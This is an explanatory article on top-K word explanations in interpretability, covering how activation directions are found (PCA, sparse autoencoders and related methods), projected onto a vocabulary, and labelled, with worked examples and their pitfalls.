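# Explaining directions in language model activations by their top-K words

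## From a direction to a word list to a label

Top-K word explanation is an interpretability technique for describing in ordinary language what a direction in a language model's activation space represents. A researcher picks a direction, scores every word in a vocabulary against it, and keeps the K words with the highest scores. The researcher then asks a person or another language model what those words have in common. The answer, usually a short phrase, becomes the direction's label.

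*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. One direction in Vicuna's last feed-forward layer produced a list that begins CBT, RTK, RT, RH, HRV, MT. ChatGPT, which labelled the lists, called this one "medical abbreviations".

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers. Each layer adds to the activation in two stages. First an attention module moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

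After the last layer, the model uses the activation to predict the next token. Each token in its vocabulary has a vector called its output embedding. The model takes the inner product of the activation with each output embedding, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It gives the highest probabilities to the tokens with the highest inner products.

Word lists depend on this last step, in which the model scores each word. If x is the activation and e is a word's output embedding, the word's score is e · x. A layer that adds m times a direction v to the activation changes the score to e · x + m(e · v). Since e · v does not depend on the text, anyone with the model's weights can calculate in advance which words v would favour. The argument is weaker for a direction in an early layer, because later layers can change what that layer added. Vicuna's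 abbreviations direction is in the last layer, with only a normalisation step between it and the scoring.

A network already comes divided into neurons, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define as the intermediate dimensions inside a feed-forward network. A neuron fires when its value is positive. Directions are worth looking at as well because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a combination too varied for a short label.

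The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts with no overlap, one per neuron. They can also represent three if each concept gets its own arrow of length 1 in the plane and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. An activation along one arrow then has an inner product of 1 with that arrow and −½ with each of the others, and a network can easily discard negative values. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, because when two do, the inner product with each of their arrows is only ½. But each neuron's activation changes for two or all three of the concepts, depending on how the arrows are oriented, so it makes more sense to label the arrows, which are directions, than the individual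 neurons.

### The four steps

1. Find the directions. Wu and colleagues took theirs from the weights of each feed-forward network, not from recorded activations. Every row of the network's output matrix is a pattern that the network can add to an activation, and since single rows tend to be polysemantic, they ran principal component analysis on the rows to get perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most. They studied the first 300 in each layer. The abbreviations direction ranks sixth in the last of Vicuna's 32 layers. Other researchers apply principal component analysis to activations, or train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary.

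2. Score a vocabulary. Each word's score is the inner product of its output embedding with the direction. LLaMA's own vocabulary contains a great many word fragments, so Wu and colleagues drew up a more readable one from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. This has consequences for what a list can contain. Web addresses and names from programming libraries fill several of the neighbouring lists, as one might expect of words from chats in which people ask for help with code.

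3. Keep K words. Here K was 15, and the full list runs: CBT, RTK, RT, RH, HRV, MT, HB, PH, PT, GnRH, HRM, PWV, RS, TB, RL.

4. Have a labeller describe them. Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as an interpreter of neurons and to sum up the words in a single concept. They showed it some worked examples, among them a list of months and weekdays with the answer "dates". If no clear concept covered more than half of the words, it was to answer "Cannot Tell".

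The label "medical abbreviations" is plausible but uncertain. GnRH is a hormone, cardiologists measure HRV and PWV, and TB is most often tuberculosis. But RTK is also a satellite-positioning technique, HRM also stands for human resource management, and CBT can be computer-based training. Fourteen of the fifteen entries consist of two or three capital letters, so "short strings of capitals" would describe the list about as well. Wu and colleagues count the case in favour of machine labellers, arguing that human annotators often find the medical connection hard to see. They may be right, but a very well-read labeller could also have found a theme in unrelated initials, and fifteen words are too few to tell which happened. ChatGPT's own classification of the label is a hint of this ambiguity. When asked to assign each label to a level of language, it put this one under morphology, the study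 of word form, although the prompt gave medical abbreviations as an example of semantics.

### What the list takes for granted

The labeller sees only the top-K words, not the direction. A good label for those words is therefore a good label for the direction only if the direction represents a single concept, that concept has a name, and the top-ranked words show it.

A direction may stand for more than one thing, and how many it appears to stand for depends partly on how many the labeller can record. In Vicuna's last layer, the eighth direction is labelled as starting with "the". Eight of its fifteen words do (theology, theater, theta and so on). The other seven are primarily, involving, mainly, alongside, throughout, specifically and regardless, which look like a group of their own. The prompt asked for a single concept and a bare majority of the words was enough to support it, so the label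 omits the second group. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) allowed more than one concept per vector in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They gave graduate students in language processing the top 30 tokens for individual feed-forward weight vectors and let them record any pattern that at least four tokens shared. On average, the students found 1.1 concepts per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text.

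A word list can be hard to label even when its words share a concept. Geva and colleagues report that their annotators spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector. The tokens came without context, and many were rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. Some patterns required knowledge that an annotator may not have. The paper's examples include villages in Europe near rivers, and negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" that mostly occur in negative sentences and questions. Geva and colleagues conclude that their results understate how many vectors encode a concept. This is plausible, but annotators can't distinguish a list whose pattern they missed from a list with no pattern, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

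Explanations use only the top of the ranking because people cannot read through a sorted list of 50,000 tokens, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) points out. Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Whether they represent the rest of the ranking well depends on how one computes the scores. For some kinds of weights, Dar and colleagues found that the top entries from the mathematically exact projection represented the whole vector poorly, so they switched to an approximation that did better.

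A list of top tokens can also seem to share a theme by chance. Geva and colleagues drew random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones and put them through the same annotation. In GPT-2, annotators tied 37% of the top tokens to some concept for real vectors and 16% for random ones; in WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The gap was proportionally wider for concepts of meaning alone, at 24.9% and 4% in GPT-2. The projection therefore picks up something real, but people will sometimes find a pattern in 30 tokens where there is none, so a partial theme in a single list is weak evidence.

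### Words or passages

The main alternative is the text-excerpt explanation. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages on which a neuron or direction is most active, and has the labeller describe what the passages share. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such explanations for neurons in GPT-2. Feldhus and Kopf trace much of the later work on automatic description to that paper.

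Passages show which inputs make a direction active, while a list made from output embeddings shows which next words the direction would favour if it were active. Directions that are active on different inputs can have the same word list. For example, one direction might be active on clinical notes and another on any text with an open bracket, but both might favour the same abbreviations.

The word list has the advantage of needing no sample text. Given the direction, one matrix multiplication produces the scores. Wu and colleagues chose their method partly because the choice of samples can bias explanations based on activations. That concern is fair, but their own ShareGPT vocabulary is also a selection.

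### K and k

The K in a top-K word list is the number of words in the list, which is different from the k in a TopK sparse autoencoder. A TopK encoder computes a value for every feature in the dictionary, keeps the k largest, and sets the others to zero, so k is the number of features that may be active on a given token. An autoencoder with k = 32 might activate 32 features on one token, and a researcher could then print K = 15 words for each of them.

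Changing K only lengthens or shortens the word list and leaves the directions as they were, whereas changing k means retraining the autoencoder, which will generally produce different directions. Notation varies between papers. Shu and colleagues write the autoencoder's number with a capital K, and Dar and colleagues write the number of words with a small k.

### Where the method came from

Researchers used top words to interpret models before today's language models existed. Topic models, which researchers have used since around 2000 to sort large collections of documents by theme, represent a topic as a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Nobody can read a topic in that form, so papers list its ten or twenty most likely words and readers name the topic themselves. In the 2010s, researchers began to use top words for word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Individual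 coordinates of ordinary embeddings are hard to interpret, so several groups trained sparse embeddings, in which most of a word's coordinates are zero. They showed what a coordinate meant by listing the words that scored highest on it.

In both cases, the thing on display was already a table of words. The inside of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains no such table, but vocabulary projection can supply one. Geva and colleagues split the output of each feed-forward layer into contributions from single weight vectors and projected each vector onto the vocabulary. One vector in GPT-2 gave the words drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi. When they projected a layer's whole output instead, the share of GPT-2's top tokens with a recognisable concept, excluding patterns of only stopwords and punctuation, fell from 36.7% to 11.8%. Dar and colleagues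 later extended the projection from feed-forward weights to attention weights.

Machine labelling began at about the same time. Wu and colleagues cite Millidge and Black, who applied automated interpretation tools to GPT-2 in 2022. Millidge and Black already used directions in the weights instead of neurons, projection to get the words, and GPT-3 to name the directions. In 2023 Bills and colleagues extended machine labelling to a whole model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. They worked mainly from passages, but the credits of their paper also list experiments with explanations based on tokens and weights. Later that year Wu and colleagues applied much the same method to LLaMA and Vicuna, with principal components as the directions and ChatGPT as the labeller.

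Much of the field has since moved to sparse autoencoders and text excerpts, but *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, goes back to using the weights. It argues that autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and add their own approximation error. It instead takes its directions from a singular value decomposition of the feed-forward matrices. This decomposition is closely related to principal component analysis and needs no training.

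## How the directions are found

Most methods for finding directions approximate vectors, usually the activations of many tokens, as weighted sums of a fixed set of directions. If the rows of a matrix X are the vectors and the rows of D are the directions, the method looks for D and a matrix of coefficients Z such that X ≈ ZD. Many pairs of Z and D fit equally well, so each method adds a constraint to select one. The constraint affects which words appear on the same list.

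A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose activations have two dimensions and depend on two concepts, medicine and law. Medicine adds the direction a = (1, 0) and law adds b = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Each concept is present on one token in ten, independently of the other, so 81% of activations are zero, 9% equal a, 9% equal b, and 1% equal their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the output embeddings of medical words point along a and those of legal words along b. A method that returned a and b would then produce one list of medical words and one of legal words.

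### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis subtracts each column's mean from X, then forms the covariance matrix C = XᵀX, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. It takes the eigenvectors of C, the vectors v for which Cv = λv, and sorts them by λ from largest to smallest. The first eigenvector is the direction along which the rows vary most. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first R eigenvectors rebuild the centred data with the smallest squared error that any R directions can achieve.

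In the example, C is proportional to a matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with λ = 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with λ = 0.4. The first lies midway between a and b, and the second along their difference, a − b. On the first component, medical and legal words both score 0.89, so the list mixes them. On the second, medical words score 0.45 and legal words −0.45, so the list could look purely medical. The label "medicine" would then leave out the direction's contrast between medicine and law.

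The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, because −v satisfies the same equation as v. With the opposite sign, the second component would have legal words at the top. Wu and colleagues take only the words with the largest positive scores, so each list omits the words at the other end of the direction.

More data would not solve the problem, because two perpendicular directions can't both match arrows that are 53 degrees apart. The covariance matrix also doesn't show that the concepts are rare. A smooth, bell-shaped cloud of points with the same covariance would have the same principal components. The method is repeatable, though, because it has no random starting point and its answer is unique except for sign, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal.

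### Independent components and non-negative factors

Independent component analysis looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, and the directions need not be perpendicular. The usual algorithm centres the data, rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, and searches for the rotation that makes the distributions of the coefficients least like a bell curve. This works because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves.

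In the example, the rescaling makes a and b perpendicular, and the rotation then finds them. The word lists are medical and legal, although the sign of each direction is again arbitrary, so someone has to decide which end to read. The method has two drawbacks for language models. In its standard form it finds no more directions than there are dimensions, and many concepts are far from independent. Medicine and hospitals, for example, tend to appear in the same passages.

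Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every entry of X, D and Z to be zero or more, so directions can add to one another but cannot cancel. Activations contain negative numbers, so the method only works for data such as neuron outputs that cannot fall below zero. Semi-non-negative factorisation still requires the coefficients Z to be zero or more, but lets the directions D contain negative numbers. This suits word lists because the factorisation then uses only one end of each direction, which is the end that the top-ranked words describe.

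But non-negativity is a weak constraint. The coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) also rebuild every activation in the example with non-negative coefficients, since b = 0.6(1, 0) + 0.8(0, 1). Legal words would score only 0.8 on the list for (0, 1), and any words whose embeddings lay closer to that axis would rank above them.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding uses the fact that few concepts are present at once. It minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), summed over all the activations, where x is one activation, the rows of D are the directions, z holds the coefficients of x, and R(z) penalises codes with many or large non-zero entries. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise longer directions with smaller coefficients could give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty.

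Classical algorithms alternate between finding sparse codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, cite K-SVD and matching pursuit as classical methods. Matching pursuit picks the direction that correlates most strongly with the activation, subtracts the part of the activation along it, and repeats this on what is left until it has picked a set number of directions.

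With a and b as the dictionary, an activation in the example needs 0.20 non-zero coefficients on average, and their sizes add up to 0.20 on average. With the two principal components, these averages rise to 0.37 and 0.26 because a and b each need both components. Among all pairs of directions that rebuild the data exactly with non-negative coefficients, a and b have the smallest total coefficient size. A sparse dictionary of two directions therefore recovers the sources that principal component analysis mixes. The example favours sparse coding because the concepts are rare and the dictionary has the right number of directions.

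### Sparse autoencoders

Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one pass through a small network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. This sum is the L1 penalty.

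Each feature has a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and a row in W_enc, which is used to detect when to add it. The two vectors differ when feature directions overlap. To detect medicine without interference from law, the encoder needs a row such as (1, −0.75), which has an inner product of 1 with the medicine direction a and 0 with the law direction b. The feature still adds a to the reconstruction, so the decoder column is the one to compare with output embeddings.

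The L1 penalty makes feature strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature should have strength s and the autoencoder gives it strength z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, and the best z is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. Shrinkage makes the reconstruction less accurate but does not change how words rank against a given direction. Gated autoencoders, which Shu and colleagues describe in their survey, avoid shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and applying the penalty only to the first computation.

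TopK autoencoders need no sparsity penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that they reconstruct activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The training loss penalises the number of active features, which can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it at k.

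A smaller k makes the sparsity constraint stricter. In the example, k = 2 would rule nothing out, because an activation in the plane never needs more than two directions. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. They also note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation by giving each its own direction, but would reveal no structure. Between these extremes, they found that a larger k made features harder to explain by short patterns of tokens but, up to a point, improved the match between single features and known concepts such as sentiment.

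Some features stop activating during training and are called dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary's features go dead without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features. A dead feature still has a decoder direction, so vocabulary projection will still return K words for it. A researcher who works only from the weights therefore needs to filter out dead features first.

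### Why a dictionary is not a basis

An autoencoder usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, so some directions are combinations of others. The same activation can therefore be written with many different sets of coefficients, whereas a basis would allow only one. Because of the sparsity constraint, the autoencoder uses a set with few nonzero coefficients.

The sparsity penalty doesn't always favour the simplest concepts. If the example dictionary gains a third direction along a + b, activations that contain both concepts need one coefficient instead of two. The average number of non-zero coefficients falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and their average total from 0.200 to 0.198, so the penalty favours a separate feature for "medicine and law together". Its word list would mix medical and legal words and look polysemantic, although the dictionary already has a clean direction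 for each. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on more compact dictionaries, describes composite features of this kind and how a sparse mixture of more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single learned feature. A mixed list from an overcomplete dictionary may therefore come from a real combination of concepts or from a failed decomposition, and the list alone does not show which.

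### Weights or activations

Wu and colleagues instead used feed-forward weights as the rows of X. This requires no text sample, so a biased sample can't affect the directions. ChatGPT could interpret around 60% of the first 300 components from Vicuna's middle layers, so the method often gives word lists with some theme.

However, the weights do not show how often the model uses them. A row for a neuron that almost never fires counts as much as an equally long row for one that fires constantly. So a component can rank first because many rows vary along it, even if the model rarely adds anything in that direction. Polysemantic rows are a good reason to look for other directions but, as in the example, they give no reason to expect the right ones to be perpendicular.

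Training an autoencoder requires a corpus, usually a large one. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. An autoencoder has nothing from which to learn a feature for a concept that never occurs in the corpus, and it may learn several features for a common one. Because Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, their features cannot reflect anything that depends on text further back.

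They chose a layer near the end of the network because it should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. This choice suits word lists poorly, because vocabulary projection is most reliable at layers that are specialised for that prediction. A dictionary trained to capture as much of the model's internal state as possible may therefore contain many directions whose top words are a poor guide to what they represent.

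### Stored activations and concept probabilities

Leask and colleagues build a dictionary from stored activations instead of training its directions. Their method, ITDA, starts with the most frequent activations, then works through the training data and uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each activation from those already stored. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new activation to the dictionary. Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. ITDA takes about 1% of the time needed to train an autoencoder, which let them apply it to Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the results were similar to or slightly worse than an autoencoder's on Pythia models and substantially worse on Gemma 2.

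The ready-made label identifies where an entry came from but not which concept it represents, because an activation is usually a mixture of concepts. In the medicine and law example, if ITDA stored a + b first and a second, it could rebuild b exactly by subtracting a from a + b, so it would never store b. Starting with the most frequent activations makes this less likely, but not for concepts that seldom occur alone. Word lists also suit these dictionaries poorly, because projecting a stored activation from the last layer onto the vocabulary only gives the model's predictions for that prompt.

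Another criticism of autoencoders is that nobody has established what their coefficients measure. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of text in which hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token. It proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's activation is approximately a linear mixture of the terms log p(concept | context), plus a constant. The coefficients to recover are therefore these log probabilities.

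When the coefficients are logarithms of probabilities, a penalty that pushes them towards zero would push concepts towards being present, because a concept that is certainly present has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Liu and colleagues instead apply the penalty after a function that approximates the exponential, which turns the logarithms back into something like probabilities. They also remove the ReLU from the encoder. Their best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with separate, supervised estimates of 27 concepts, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for several kinds of autoencoder.

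The theory is more explicit than is usual for autoencoders, but its conditions are hard to meet. One is that the context leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, and ordinary text is often ambiguous. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the supervised estimates are of log-probabilities, which the method is designed to recover. On 113 classification datasets, the method often did better than autoencoders when there were few training examples, but Liu and colleagues report that these differences were not statistically significant. The method's decoder columns are still directions, so the same word-list procedure applies to them.

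### Different runs, different features

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

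The consequences for labels depend on which features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and tended to respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features still spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in each run, but the individual directions within it differed. A label on any one direction in such a group therefore depends partly on the seed.

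Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite pattern among the most important features. They measured importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This result conflicts with that of Gerasimov and colleagues only at the very top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model.

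Delisle and Tan trace the reversal to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers produce these values, which attract attention to those tokens largely regardless of content. As a result, the first principal component can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that one component in many equally good ways. Suppose the component points along (1, 0) and the activation is (6, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 6 gives (6, 0). Two features, one 60 degrees to each side and both with strength 6, also give (6, 0) because their sideways parts cancel. The total strength is 6 in the first solution and 12 in the second, so an L1 penalty favors the first, but TopK with k of 2 or more allows both equally.

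Their comparison of activation functions fits this explanation. The table gives the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run. Two features counted as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Variance on first component | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100% |
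| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the rate from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards was simpler and also worked in most cases, bringing the rate to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Neither method made the whole dictionary reproducible. With the first component removed, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred.

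Top-word labels are especially misleading for features that rebuild the first component in this way. Most of such a feature's direction lies outside the component, so the outside part largely determines its top words. Other features active at the same time cancel that part, so the top words may describe an effect that the full reconstruction doesn't have. These features make up only about 1% of those in use, but a researcher who labels the most important features first will encounter them immediately.

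Two directions from different runs can count as the same feature when their cosine is 0.7, even if their top-K words are quite different. At that cosine, one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The narrower features' word lists may be easier to label, and each label may be correct. But a researcher who finds no punctuation feature cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept, because a smaller dictionary might have contained that feature.

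Feature absorption leaves gaps in what a general feature responds to. In *Tree SAE*'s example, one feature responds to female names and another specialises in "Lily". Training then tends to make the general feature respond to female names other than "Lily". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines absorption as the general feature being inactive on part of a narrower concept that it should include.

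The cause is the sparsity penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows this with a result from Chanin and colleagues. Let w₁ be the direction for female names and w₂ a perpendicular direction specific to "Lily", both of length 1. An ordinary female name gives the activation w₁, and "Lily" gives w₁ + w₂. A dictionary containing w₁ and w₂ needs two active features for "Lily", with a total strength of 2. If the dictionary instead contains w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it needs one, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss.

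The general feature's direction is w₁ in both dictionaries, so its top words and label are the same whether or not it has a gap. The gap becomes apparent only when someone uses the label to predict where the feature will be active. The specialised feature's word list does change, because its direction now includes w₁, and other female names may join the words specific to "Lily".

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise as dictionaries become wider and sparser. It also notes that researchers measure these rates against directions from supervised classifiers, not against the model's own units. A model might treat "Lily" separately from other names, and then the dictionary with the gap would describe it correctly. Several groups are working on training methods to reduce both problems. For example, *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty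 for spreading one concept over several redundant features.

### Concepts that are clusters or curves

All of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is doubtful for some concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that varied in a single respect, such as the day of the week, a colour, an age or a temperature. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together, and the days of the week formed a cycle. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens also changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

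Word lists can mislead when a concept spans more than one direction, such as the cycle of days. Suppose that the output embeddings of the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, which takes two perpendicular directions to describe. If one direction passes through Monday, its top three days are Monday, Tuesday and Sunday. The other's are Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday. A labeller might call the first "start of the week" and the second "midweek". Both labels sound reasonable, but neither describes the whole cycle, and both depend on where the axes fall, which could change in another run.

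Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an autoencoder can represent such a shape. A small group of features can span all of it, or many features can each cover a small region. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with some parts divided more finely than necessary and others represented several times. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, the autoencoder captured the shapes best when k, the number of active features, was about 4, and did worse when k was lower or higher. They suggest that this geometry explains part of the instability between runs, and warn that inspecting one direction at a time may produce a spurious meaning. They propose looking for groups of features that tend to activate together or to exclude one another, but concede that this is unreliable in real autoencoders, where features often mix several roles.

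An older approach labels clusters of words instead of directions. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, collected activations for about 25,000 words in up to ten contexts each. Their algorithm put every word occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merged clusters until 1,000 remained, keeping the variation within them as small as possible. They compared the clusters with existing categories such as suffixes, parts of speech and groups in the WordNet dictionary. Depending on the model, 43.6% to 72.4% of clusters had at least 90% of their words in one category.

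The remaining clusters need a labeller, as top-K lists do. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) showed people each cluster as a word cloud, with example sentences available for context. Six linguists used it on the language model BERT and produced 174 concept labels. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models of program code and had language models write the labels. Early prompts left out the surrounding code, and the labeller called a cluster of "<" signs an opening bracket, though the signs marked type constraints. Very common tokens such as semicolons also tended to dominate clusters, so Sharma and colleagues removed them before clustering.

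Unlike a direction, a cluster has a boundary, so its labeller sees a list of its members instead of the top K words. The researcher does not have to choose K, but usually has to choose the number of clusters. The words in a cluster also come from actual passages, and the same word can belong to different clusters in different contexts. However, hard clustering assigns each token to only one group, while a combination of directions can represent a token as medical, plural and French at once.

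In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) soften the boundaries by giving each token a degree of membership in each cluster. They compressed activations from GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models to 50 dimensions, then looked for dense regions. In the median case, only 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster, and coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. These clusters can therefore supplement a dictionary of directions, but they leave much of the activation space undescribed. A language model then judged whether each cluster in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B was better explained by the current token or the next one. In each model, it classed more than 93% of clusters as concerning the current token and none as concerning the next token alone, so most of these concepts would be hard to identify from output embeddings.

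## How the words are scored and chosen

To turn a direction v into a word list, a researcher needs a rule that scores every word w. Researchers use four main rules, which can produce quite different lists for the same direction.

| Rule | Score of word w | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the output embedding e_w | e_w · v | Adding v to the last layer's activation raises the model's score for w as the next token |
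| Cosine similarity | (e_w · v) / (‖e_w‖ ‖v‖) | The embedding of w points in nearly the same direction as v, whatever its length |
| Input embedding i_w | i_w · v, or the cosine | The vector for w points along v when it enters the model |
| The word's own activation | Strength of the feature when the model reads w | Reading w makes the feature active |

Vocabulary projection scores words by taking the inner product of the direction with their output embeddings. Researchers often call it the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist.

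An input embedding is the vector that represents a token as it enters the first layer. GPT-2 uses one table of vectors for both input and output, but many models have two separate tables. Output embeddings suit directions near the end of the network, and input embeddings suit directions in the first few layers, where activations still resemble them.

One way to score a word is to run the model on it alone and measure how strongly the feature activates. If x(w) is the activation for w at the chosen layer, the score is ReLU(r_f · (x(w) − b_pre) + b_f), where r_f is the feature's encoder row and b_f is its offset. This score reflects everything the earlier layers do to the word, but it requires a run for every word in the vocabulary, and a word on its own lacks the context that many features depend on.

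*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives examples of lists based on activation. For one feature that responds to "Bayesian", the top five words are Jacobian, Dirichlet, bilinear, piecewise and variational, which seem to share a topic. For another, all five are versions of "Ba" with different capitalisation or, presumably, spacing, so that feature seems to detect the word's first letters.

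### Embedding length

The inner product equals ‖e_w‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the word's embedding e_w and the direction v. Since ‖v‖ is the same for every word, the inner product ranks words by ‖e_w‖ cos θ, while cosine similarity ranks them by cos θ alone.

Suppose a direction of length 1 has something to do with surgery, and five words have the following made-up embeddings.

| Word | Length | Cosine | Inner product | Rank by inner product | Rank by cosine |
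|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 | 5 |
| doctor | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2 | 4 |
| biopsy | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| suture | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 4 | 2 |
| -ectomy | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5 | 1 |

The inner product and cosine similarity rank the words in exactly opposite orders. With K = 3, the inner product gives people, doctor and biopsy, which a labeller might call "medical care". Cosine similarity gives -ectomy, suture and biopsy, which sound more like "surgical procedures".

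The inner product better predicts the direction's effect on the model's output. If the last layer adds 2v, the odds of "people" relative to "-ectomy" rise by a factor of e^(2 × 0.82), or about 5, even though "-ectomy" has the higher cosine. But someone who wants to know what the direction represents may prefer the cosine, especially if the length of a word's vector reflects something unrelated to meaning.

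Shu and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper, state that frequent words tend to have longer embeddings. If so, scoring by inner product will put common words on many lists regardless of what the directions encode, which is one form of frequency bias. The relationship may not hold in every model, but comparing embedding lengths with word counts is an easy way to check.

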